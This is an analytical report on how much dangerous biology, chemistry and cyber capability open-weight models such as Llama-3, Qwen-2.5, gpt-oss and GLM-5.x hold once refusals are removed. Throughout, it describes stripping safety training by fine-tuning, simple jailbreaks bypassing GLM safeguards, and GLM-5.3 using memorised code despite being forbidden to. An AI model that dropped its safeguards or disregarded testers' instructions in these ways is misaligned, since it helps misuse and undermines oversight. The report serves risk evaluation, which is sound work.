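The small models know much less about chemistry and cybersecurity than about biology, at least as measured by WMDP. The released 1B Llama model scores 0.40 in chemistry and 0.36 in cybersecurity, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. At 405B, the scores are 0.73 and 0.62. Accuracy rises most in chemistry, by 33 points, compared with 28 in biology and 26 in cybersecurity. After correction for guessing, chemistry rises from 0.20 to 0.64 and cybersecurity from 0.15 to 0.49, so both more than triple, while biology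 nearly doubles.

The growth also continues at larger sizes. From 8B to 405B, accuracy rises by 20 points in chemistry and 16 in cybersecurity, compared with 12 in biology. The biology scores alone could therefore understate how much knowledge is still increasing in the largest models.

The gaps by method A, calculated in the same way as before, are mostly smaller than in biology because accuracy is lower:

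| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

In cybersecurity, the Llama gap grows at every step, including from 8B to 70B. The released Llama-3.3-70B complied with only 12% of the cyber requests, and its gain in knowledge over the 8B model was large enough to outweigh that. In chemistry, the gap is about the same at 8B and 70B. By method B, the 405B model has the widest gap of the Llama models in both subjects, at 0.59 in chemistry and 0.51 in cybersecurity.

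The Qwen results show most clearly why the causes of the gap's growth need to be separated. From 1.5B to 72B, the stripped model's score rises by almost the same amount in all three subjects, 0.23 in biology and 0.24 in chemistry and cybersecurity. But the gap grows by 0.55 in biology, 0.40 in chemistry and 0.34 in cybersecurity. The whole difference comes from the released versions. The small released model complied with more of the biological requests than of the others and knew more biology, so its biology score started higher and fell more with size. The stripped scores therefore don't support the conclusion that hidden danger grows much faster in biology, even though the gap does.

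### Answer quality

Stripping by method B usually makes a model worse at answering ordinary questions, but less so for larger models. On the harmless trivia questions, the 8B Llama model's average rating fell 23 points, from 0.93 to 0.70. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points, and the 405B model lost 5, scoring 0.92 after stripping. The drop doesn't shrink steadily with size, since the 3B model lost 15 points, fewer than the 8B model. In the Qwen family, the two smallest models lost 14 and 18 points, and the three largest lost between 5 and 8. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

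Method A caused almost no damage. No Llama model lost more than 2 points, and the largest Qwen loss was 5 points, in the 1.5B model.

Method B's scores probably understate how much more useful a large stripped model is than a small one, because the formula leaves out answer quality. As a crude illustration, multiplying each stripped model's biology score by its trivia rating gives 0.19 for the 1B Llama model and 0.63 for the 405B model. The larger model's score is then more than three times the smaller one's, compared with about twice before the adjustment. The exact factor means little, because trivia ratings don't measure how well a model explains a laboratory method. The direction of the change is more credible, because an incoherent answer is of little use on any subject.

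Damaged answers may also distort the compliance rate. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, on harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. Some versions trained to give one-word or one-letter answers answered the harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, which made the models seem less safe when they had actually become less capable. Dombrowski and colleagues used a different grader, StrongREJECT, and their fine-tuning didn't produce such extreme failures. Still, automated grades are less trustworthy when a model is visibly damaged, which is another reason to rely more on method A's figures where they exist.

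### Accidental removal

For the case study, Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of each model on harmless material, to imitate a developer who weakens refusal by accident. In the more compliant version, compliance with biological requests rose from 2% to 34% at 1B, from almost nothing to 86% at 8B, and from 3% to 77% at 405B. The gaps are 0.18, 0.63 and 0.63. In the largest model, harmless fine-tuning raised compliance nearly as much as the deliberate attempt by method B, which reached 80%.

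Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always remove refusal. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, the share of harmful replies changed little. Only the 1B Llama model became more harmful on average. The two studies used different training material, requests and graders, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that each of these can change the conclusion. For a large open-weight model, it seems safer to say that harmless fine-tuning can expose most of the latent capability than to predict how often it will.

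### How far the case study reaches

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families aren't enough to establish a general pattern. The Llama series also mixes versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, so its models differ in more than size. *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's description of the smallest model, explains that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning larger networks and then training them partly on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B. The small models may therefore know more than models of that size would have learned from text alone. If so, the Llama figures understate the effect of size on knowledge. The incomplete stripping of the small models has the opposite effect, making the growth in danger look too steep. The size of either effect is unknown.

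Parameter count is a poor guide across families. Qwen-2.5-72B has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B, but its accuracy is almost the same in biology (0.84 compared with 0.85) and slightly higher in cybersecurity. The Llama model is clearly ahead only in chemistry, by 9 points. The Qwen developers also describe the two as competitive on general tests. Training material and methods evidently matter a great deal, and the case study can't separate their effects from the effect of size. It shows that latent capability grew with size within each of the two families, but it doesn't show that models of the same size are equally dangerous.

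The models also had fairly simple safeguards, since their developers had trained them to prefer refusals without adding special protection against later modification. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that Llama-3.1-8B and 70B mostly refused without giving a reason, while most of the newer models it tested explained their refusals on ethical grounds. It suggests that the older models' safety training may have been cruder. The case study doesn't show how large the gap would be for models designed to resist stripping, although Dombrowski and colleagues note that later tests found early versions of such models fairly brittle.

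Meta's own tests show that a high score on the formula need not mean much practical help. Contrary to the general criticism by Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta did publish an outline of its chemical and biological assessment for Llama 3. Teams of two spent six hours writing fictional attack plans, some with only the internet and some with a Llama 3 model as well, and experts scored the plans. The model made no significant difference, either across all the teams or for the 70B and 405B models separately. That trial measured what the model added to the internet, while the safety gap compares the model with its own refusing version, so both results can be true. Meta also had the 70B and 405B models attempt a simulated ransomware attack on their own, 20 and 23 times respectively. They found open services on the target network but never broke in, even though they had answered more than half of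 the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly.

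## What do newer models and realistic tasks show?

In Meta's tests, its Llama 3 models never broke into the simulated network they attacked. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

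Such tests measure useful help better than multiple-choice questions do, because the model must produce a working attack or an answer that a specialist would accept. But most of the evaluators tested only released models. The most direct evidence about the capability hidden by refusal comes from the developers OpenAI and Thinking Machines, which also removed refusal from models of their own.

### What stripping revealed in gpt-oss and Inkling

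OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, 120B and 20B. Before the release, its researchers put the larger model through worst-case fine-tuning, further training meant to find the most dangerous performance a model can reach. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist material and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

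The researchers made one version that had merely stopped refusing. It turned down almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They trained a second version to do well in biology using a web browser, and a third to do well in cybersecurity exercises.

One of the biology tests shows hidden capability clearly. The model writes long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model marks them against detailed guides. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training it scored above 20%, which is roughly the score OpenAI gives for human experts. Dombrowski and colleagues could not find a direct test of dangerous help when they built their toolkit, and this one comes close to that.

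Part of that rise came from the extra training, which made the model better at biology, rather than from latent capability. Worst-case fine-tuning therefore gives a higher figure than removing refusal alone would. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across their biology tests to removing refusal and using the browser.

Their three other biology tests consist mostly of harmless questions that the released model was willing to answer, so stripping its refusals could reveal little. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used and that could not be found online, then asked what had gone wrong when someone made a particular mistake. On another, which involves finding errors in biological protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert mark of 54%. It seems to have been much better at written questions than at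 the troubleshooting that laboratory work requires.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on a multiple-choice test of practical know-how and lower on the other three tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher on those four tests than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could use a browser.

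On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, which also included Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but its lead was usually small. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, and they acknowledge that this understates those models' worst-case capabilities. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was.

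According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had also placed o3 below High, but it was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may not have been far below that level.

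The cybersecurity results were different. The released gpt-oss never refused a task, so stripping its refusals could not uncover any hidden capability. Further training slightly raised its score on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text, but the rise was within the margin of error and the model still did worse than o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the evaluators gave it hints.

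Most of the failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, handling tools badly and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with the model's knowledge of hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by doing so on a live system.

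gpt-oss had a wide safety gap on plainly dangerous requests but none on requests that looked like ordinary security exercises, a difference that a single figure for the model would not have shown.

Thinking Machines, an American company, ran a similar study of Inkling and Inkling-Small, the two open-weight models it released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then testing their cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. These versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit, tested the models in the same areas before release and also found nothing that would meaningfully add to the danger.

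This finding is compatible with a wide safety gap. If other open models are also dangerous once their refusals are removed, a stripped Inkling could match them and still give far more help than the released version. Thinking Machines adds that removing refusals revealed no "substantially greater capability" on its tests, which suggests that the gap was small. But it published no scores or compliance rates, so it is unclear whether the stripped models had little dangerous capability or the released models already showed most of it.

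### Released models that rarely refuse

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model of its time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, gave the released model offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that it could not complete the cyber test.

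CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, reported a more mixed result. The testers wrote 30 cyber requests with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known wording meant to stop a model from refusing. They also gave it ten tasks, each up to 300 turns long, that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software but didn't mention malice. GLM-5.2 refused none of these.

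GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. The testers measured how fully it answered but not whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily it answers, but not whether its answers are useful.

GLM-5.2 seems to respond more to how a request is framed than to what its answer would make possible, which would explain why the two evaluations differ. This is a problem for the compliance rate, which Dombrowski and colleagues measure with openly dangerous requests. On requests like CAISI's 30, the released GLM-5.2 would have a low compliance rate, and the formula would give it a wide safety gap in cybersecurity. On the attack-building tasks, its compliance rate is already 100%, so stripping can't raise it and the gap is zero, however capable the model is.

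Suppose one model completes half of a set of attack tasks and never refuses. Stripping refusals would change nothing, so its gap is zero. Another model refuses every task as released and completes a tenth of them once stripped, so its gap is 0.1. The second model has the wider gap even though the first can complete five times as many attack tasks.

GLM-5.3, which followed in August, is similar. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the officially released version on 13 attack scenarios, based partly on real incidents, and that the model refused none of them. It has some safeguards against other requests, but Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not change the weights. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.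 Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts at any of the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set.

None of these evaluators reported results for a stripped GLM or Kimi model. CAISI says it left the safeguards in the weights active, so its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The lack of results for stripped models matters less for measuring cybersecurity capability than it would have for Llama-3. If a released model attempts every task, its failures come from a lack of ability or a poor test, so its expressed capability is a fair guide to its latent capability.

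The GLM models don't fit one part of the earlier pattern. Llama-3.1-405B appeared harmless in the case study until someone removed its refusals, but anyone can use much of the GLM models' cybersecurity capability by asking in technical terms. One reason may be that security professionals also build attacks, to test whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused to help would be less useful to them.

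### Building attacks on real software

Several institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can score up to 16 points per flaw, with the highest score for arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. The test runs the attack to see what it achieves, so the model gets no points for a confident but wrong explanation.

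The table shows the average share of available points. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Weights | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 24% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | – | 52% |
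| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | – | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | – | – |

The providers' external filters on the closed models were switched off for the two sets of government tests in the first columns, so those figures show what the models can do, and the public would get less from them. The results for GLM-5.2 agree well across three sets of tests, which makes the much higher figure for GLM-5.3 more credible. CAISI later scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 out of 16 (61%). That score isn't directly comparable with the Japanese figure, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one.

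The models differed more sharply at the top of the scale than in their averages. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of the 41 flaws. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven and gained control over which instruction the program would run next on the other. GLM-5.2 reached that level on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

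Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the most capable models. Kimi K3 did not refuse to try, so its zero is evidence about its ability, unlike the released gpt-oss's zero on dangerous biology questions, which was evidence only of refusal. A strong new open-weight model can therefore earn a fair number of points for the earlier steps of a task and still be unable to do the most dangerous version of it.

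Anthropic compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had at first restricted to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working exploits from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts, a success rate of 12%, and 56 from Mythos Preview, a rate of 14%. If the attempts were independent, this difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to lax safeguards. But the comparison also makes Anthropic's own model look less exceptional, and the Japanese and American results are consistent with it.

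Attacking a whole network requires a model to keep a plan going for much longer. The Last Ones, the network that Kimi K3 completed once, has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Of the two most reliable publicly released ones, one completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven of ten.

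Irregular's tests separate technical skill from persistence more clearly. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model solved three short tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after a first failure. In the long scenarios, it often surveyed the target or completed an early stage of the attack, but it never finished an attack. It also solved none of the open-ended tasks, which involved looking for flaws in real software.

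Irregular rated GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though less reliable. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. But all three closed models in Irregular's comparison did better than GLM-5.2 on the long scenarios. A test with only short tasks would have missed this difference, and a multiple-choice test such as WMDP is even less able to detect it.

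GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 long scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It moved from one compromised program to services inside the network, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Completing a scenario once is little evidence of reliability, however. Closed models also remained well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, slightly different test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The article also cites a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months.

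### How realistic tests can mislead

Japan's institute almost published the opposite conclusion about GLM-5.3. In its first round of tests, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. The institute then found in the records that GLM-5.3 had submitted no attack for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The program connecting the model to the test had also preserved its reasoning in only about 6% of the exchanges.

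The institute then made three changes, mainly to how this program stored the model's reasoning and passed it back. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, almost 14 times the first result, while GLM-5.2's rose only from 2.80 to 3.37. The institute did not establish which change mattered most. It did not report refusal as a factor in these results, so a test can understate a model's capability even when the model is willing to help.

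According to 日本時事新聞, the institute warns that failing to observe a capability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, since users can freely change its tools and instructions. The warning also applies to Kimi K3, which scored 0 out of 41 under the conditions tested but might do better with better tools. UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary and could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Wallace and colleagues likewise caution that they gave gpt-oss fairly basic tools, and that a more elaborate system, with several copies of the model sharing the work, might have done better.

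Other features of these tests make models look more dangerous than they are. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are their fixes and, in some cases, working attacks, so a model may have seen them in training. Irregular found direct signs of memorization in a different test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used memorized code, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the testers expressly forbade it.

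This casts some doubt on one of GLM-5.3's most striking scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3. But relying on memory could make all of these models look better at discovering new flaws than they are.

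The targets are also easier than real ones. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, so an attacker who controlled V8 would still have to get past the barriers that a complete browser puts between a web page and the rest of the computer. The Last Ones has no defenders, sets no penalty for triggering alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers built in. Kimi K3's success therefore suggests that it could attack a small, weakly protected network if someone first gave it access, which is how UK AISI and CAISI read the result.

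Even with these limits, a working attack is much stronger evidence of danger than a high WMDP score. The result may not carry over to other targets, but a multiple-choice test like WMDP doesn't show whether the model can use its knowledge at all.

### Biology in a real laboratory

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack itself, but a biological attack still requires a person to do the physical work. An evaluator therefore also needs to know whether the model's help makes that person more successful.

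Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. Unlike the tests of gpt-oss, the trial was not designed to compare a released model with a version that had its refusals removed.

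Models of that period already scored very well on written tests. GPT-4 had answered 82% of the WMDP biology questions correctly in 2024, and gpt-oss, released the same summer as the models in the trial, passed OpenAI's expert mark on written questions about biological threats after the company fine-tuned it. If such scores translated directly into practical danger, the novices with AI help should have done clearly better. A stripped model's score of 0.82 is therefore a poor estimate of how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

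There are several plausible reasons. A novice may not know what to ask or how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Some laboratory skills come mainly from practice, and correct written instructions don't supply them. Models may also not be good enough at finding mistakes in a procedure, which a beginner is likely to need help with. In the protocol tests, gpt-oss remained below experts at this. Meta's earlier trial also found no significant benefit, although its participants only wrote plans.

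The models may still have helped a little, because a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had about 76 people. For a task that half of them complete, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. The trial also does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could ask better questions and recognise errors.

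Above all, a null result from mid-2025 can't settle what later models do. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about two months apart, and the Japanese institute's average cybersecurity score rose from 3.37 for the first to 8.34 for the second. Models' biology capabilities may not change as fast, but the mid-2025 result still offers little reassurance about a model released at the end of 2026. The evidence on newer open-weight models is also weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, because CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were right.

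### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing OpenAI's two gpt-oss models would have been a good test of whether hidden capability grows with size, because they were released together and one has six times as many parameters as the other. But Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only the 120B model, the more capable of the two, because they wanted to know the worst that could happen. That was reasonable for deciding whether to release the models, but it means there is no 20B result to compare with the 120B one.

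Thinking Machines removed refusals from both Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, but it reported one conclusion for the pair. Without separate scores, readers can't tell whether removing refusals revealed more dangerous capability in the larger model.

Comparing whatever models are available would be a misleading way to fill this gap, as the two GLM models show. Irregular puts GLM-5.2 at 750B parameters, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts its successor at 320B. If both figures are right, the newer model is less than half the size of the older one. But it scored about two and a half times as much on ExploitBench and completed three of Irregular's long scenarios, while GLM-5.2 completed none.

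A likely cause is training. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. Such training could give a smaller model skills that a larger one lacks. A forecast based on parameter count alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

This doesn't refute the pattern in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Dombrowski and colleagues compared models that shared much of their training, and size may well matter when training is held constant. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Neither can comparing gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and the GLM models, which come from three companies and were tested in different ways.

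The newer studies support the claim that open-weight models can have substantial dangerous capabilities, whether refusal hides them, as with gpt-oss in biology, or the released model shows them openly, as with GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. The evidence that these capabilities grow steadily with size still rests mainly on the two model families from 2024. To extend it, evaluators would need to take several sizes of one current model, remove refusal equally well from each, and test them all on tasks as demanding as those in the newer studies.

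## How well does the trend forecast the danger of a future release?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so developers and governments want to know how dangerous the next one will be before its weights are public. They could extrapolate from size, assuming that larger models will continue the rise in dangerous capability seen in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, but this fails even within the Llama family. They could also test today's closed models without their safeguards and estimate how long open models will take to match them. This method gave a roughly correct forecast for GLM-5.3, but that is only one case.

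### Extending the Llama line

Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rises 28 points, from 57% for Llama-3.2-1B to 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. The larger model has about 400 times as many parameters, which is 2.6 tenfold increases (10^2.6 ≈ 400), so accuracy rises about 11 points for each tenfold increase in size.

If that rate continued, a 4,050B model would score 96%, a model of about 10,000B would score 100%, and a 40,500B model would score an impossible 106%. But the rate had already dropped among the largest Llama models. Accuracy rises by only about 3 points from 70B to 405B, which is about three quarters of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At that slower rate, the 4,050B model would score 89%.

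The method can also be tested on existing models, using the published scores. Between 1B and 8B, accuracy rises by about 18 points per tenfold increase in model size. A straight line through those two results alone predicts 90% at 70B and 103% at 405B, but the actual scores are 82% and 85%.

An S-shaped curve flattens as it nears 100%, so it can't forecast an accuracy above that. The usual way to fit one is to convert the share of questions that a model knows, *k*, into log-odds, ln(*k* / (1 − *k*)), and assume that the log-odds rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in size. After correction for guessing, *k* is 0.43 for the 1B model and 0.64 for the 8B model, so the log-odds rise from −0.30 to 0.58, or 0.96 per tenfold increase. At that rate, accuracy would reach 86% at 70B and 93% at 405B. The forecast for 405B is still about 8 points too high, nearly as much as the real gain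 from 8B to 70B.

The test's maximum score of 1 would limit even a better curve. Meta released Llama-3.1-405B in 2024, and a stripped version would score 0.85 if it complied fully. A future model can therefore score at most 18% higher, however much more useful it is to an attacker.

The cybersecurity questions leave more room for improvement. Accuracy on them rises from 36% to 62% across the Llama models, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in size. For a model with about 750B parameters, the trend predicts 65%, only slightly better than Llama-3.1-405B. Nobody relying on that prediction would have expected GLM-5.3, which is about that size, to complete several multi-stage attacks, as it has, when Llama-3.1-405B failed in all 23 attempts to break into Meta's simulated network.

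### From knowledge to completed attacks

WMDP accuracy rises smoothly partly because a model gets credit for each fact separately. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, requires 32 steps:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
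|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 90% would barely change the number of attacks it completes, but raising it from 90% to 98% would take the model from almost never finishing to finishing half the time.

This simple calculation roughly fits the results on The Last Ones, even though real steps aren't equally hard and a model can often retry one. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, Kimi K3 17 and the leading American models 28.5. Those averages correspond to per-step success rates of about 92%, 96% and 99%, at which a model would complete the attack in about 7%, 25% and 80% of attempts. Kimi K3 actually completed one attempt in ten, and the two most reliable publicly released American models completed six and seven in ten.

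A record of complete failure is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber tasks, at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving its tasks within a few months, and Kimi K3 has since done so too, although extending the trend would have predicted zero for 2026. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models less to basic cybersecurity knowledge than to how reliably models keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks. AISI is more cautious about its own simulated networks, where a stalled model's record doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

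### Three models that size cannot rank

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 provide an unusually clean test of parameter count because they use the same base model, according to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*. The page lists 753B parameters for GLM-5.3 and attributes all of its gains to post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* incorrectly put the model at 320B.

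Sources give slightly different parameter counts, but the gap of about 1% doesn't affect a forecast. KrASIA quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie as describing a 743B base. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* explains that 744B is the company's headline figure for the model family, while 753B is the count in the published files.

Z.ai's page also compares the two models with Kimi K3 on the cybersecurity tests CyberGym (finding known flaws), ExploitBench (building attacks) and ExploitGym. ExploitGym counts how many of 869 attack-building tasks a model completes within a time limit.

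| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 29 | 39 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 36 | 70 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 105 | 130 | 54.4% |

Kimi K3 falls between the two GLM models on every test. The GLM models are the same size, so a forecast from parameter count alone would give them the same score and could not place Kimi K3 between them, whatever its size.

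The forecast also depends on which test is used. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the CyberGym score rises by only 7 points, but the number of ExploitGym tasks completed within two hours more than triples. A forecast based only on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, would have missed most of the change in the ability to exploit them. Z.ai ran many of these tests itself, but outside institutes also found a large jump between the two models on ExploitBench.

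### Other measures of scale

*Beyond the Binary* describes model size as an imperfect but still somewhat useful proxy for capability and risk. Size is a reasonable basis for crude sorting. Some of the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and it would be odd to assess them all as equally risky. Size is much less helpful for comparing models near the frontier.

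One reason is that many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model selects a few experts for each word fragment. The GLM models have 256 experts in most layers and choose eight per fragment, plus one that is always active. Z.ai reports that GLM-5, the first model in the family, has 744B parameters, of which 40B are active for each fragment. Llama-3.1-405B uses all its parameters for every fragment. GLM-5 is therefore almost twice as large as the Llama model by total parameters but about a tenth of its size by active parameters. The Llama trend for cybersecurity predicts an accuracy of 65% for 744B parameters and 52% for 40B, and there is no clear reason to prefer either prediction.

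Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, combines size with the amount of training text. A common approximation for pretraining is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of text fragments. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives a pretraining set of 27 trillion fragments, so with 40 billion active parameters, C is 6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion, or about 6.5 × 10²⁴. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its C is 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly six times as much. If pretraining compute determined danger, the Llama model should be better at hacking than GLM-5.

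The approximation leaves out data quality. By the same formula, Qwen-2.5-72B used about a fifth as much compute as Llama-3.1-405B, yet its biology accuracy was almost equal. Within the Qwen family, which shares one pretraining dataset, compute rises in step with size, so we can't tell from the rising scores whether compute or size is the better predictor.

The trend also leaves out later training, which produced all of the improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks, yet writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Since a developer with full records of its own training underestimated the result, an outsider who knows only the parameter count has little chance of predicting it.

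Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Meta did with its smallest Llama models, can also make size a poor guide to capability. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind leading American models at building exploits, and notes that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling from Anthropic. A distilled model might learn to imitate the visible steps of an attack without becoming reliable enough to finish one. But the uneven scores are only circumstantial evidence of distillation, since ordinary differences in training could also produce them.

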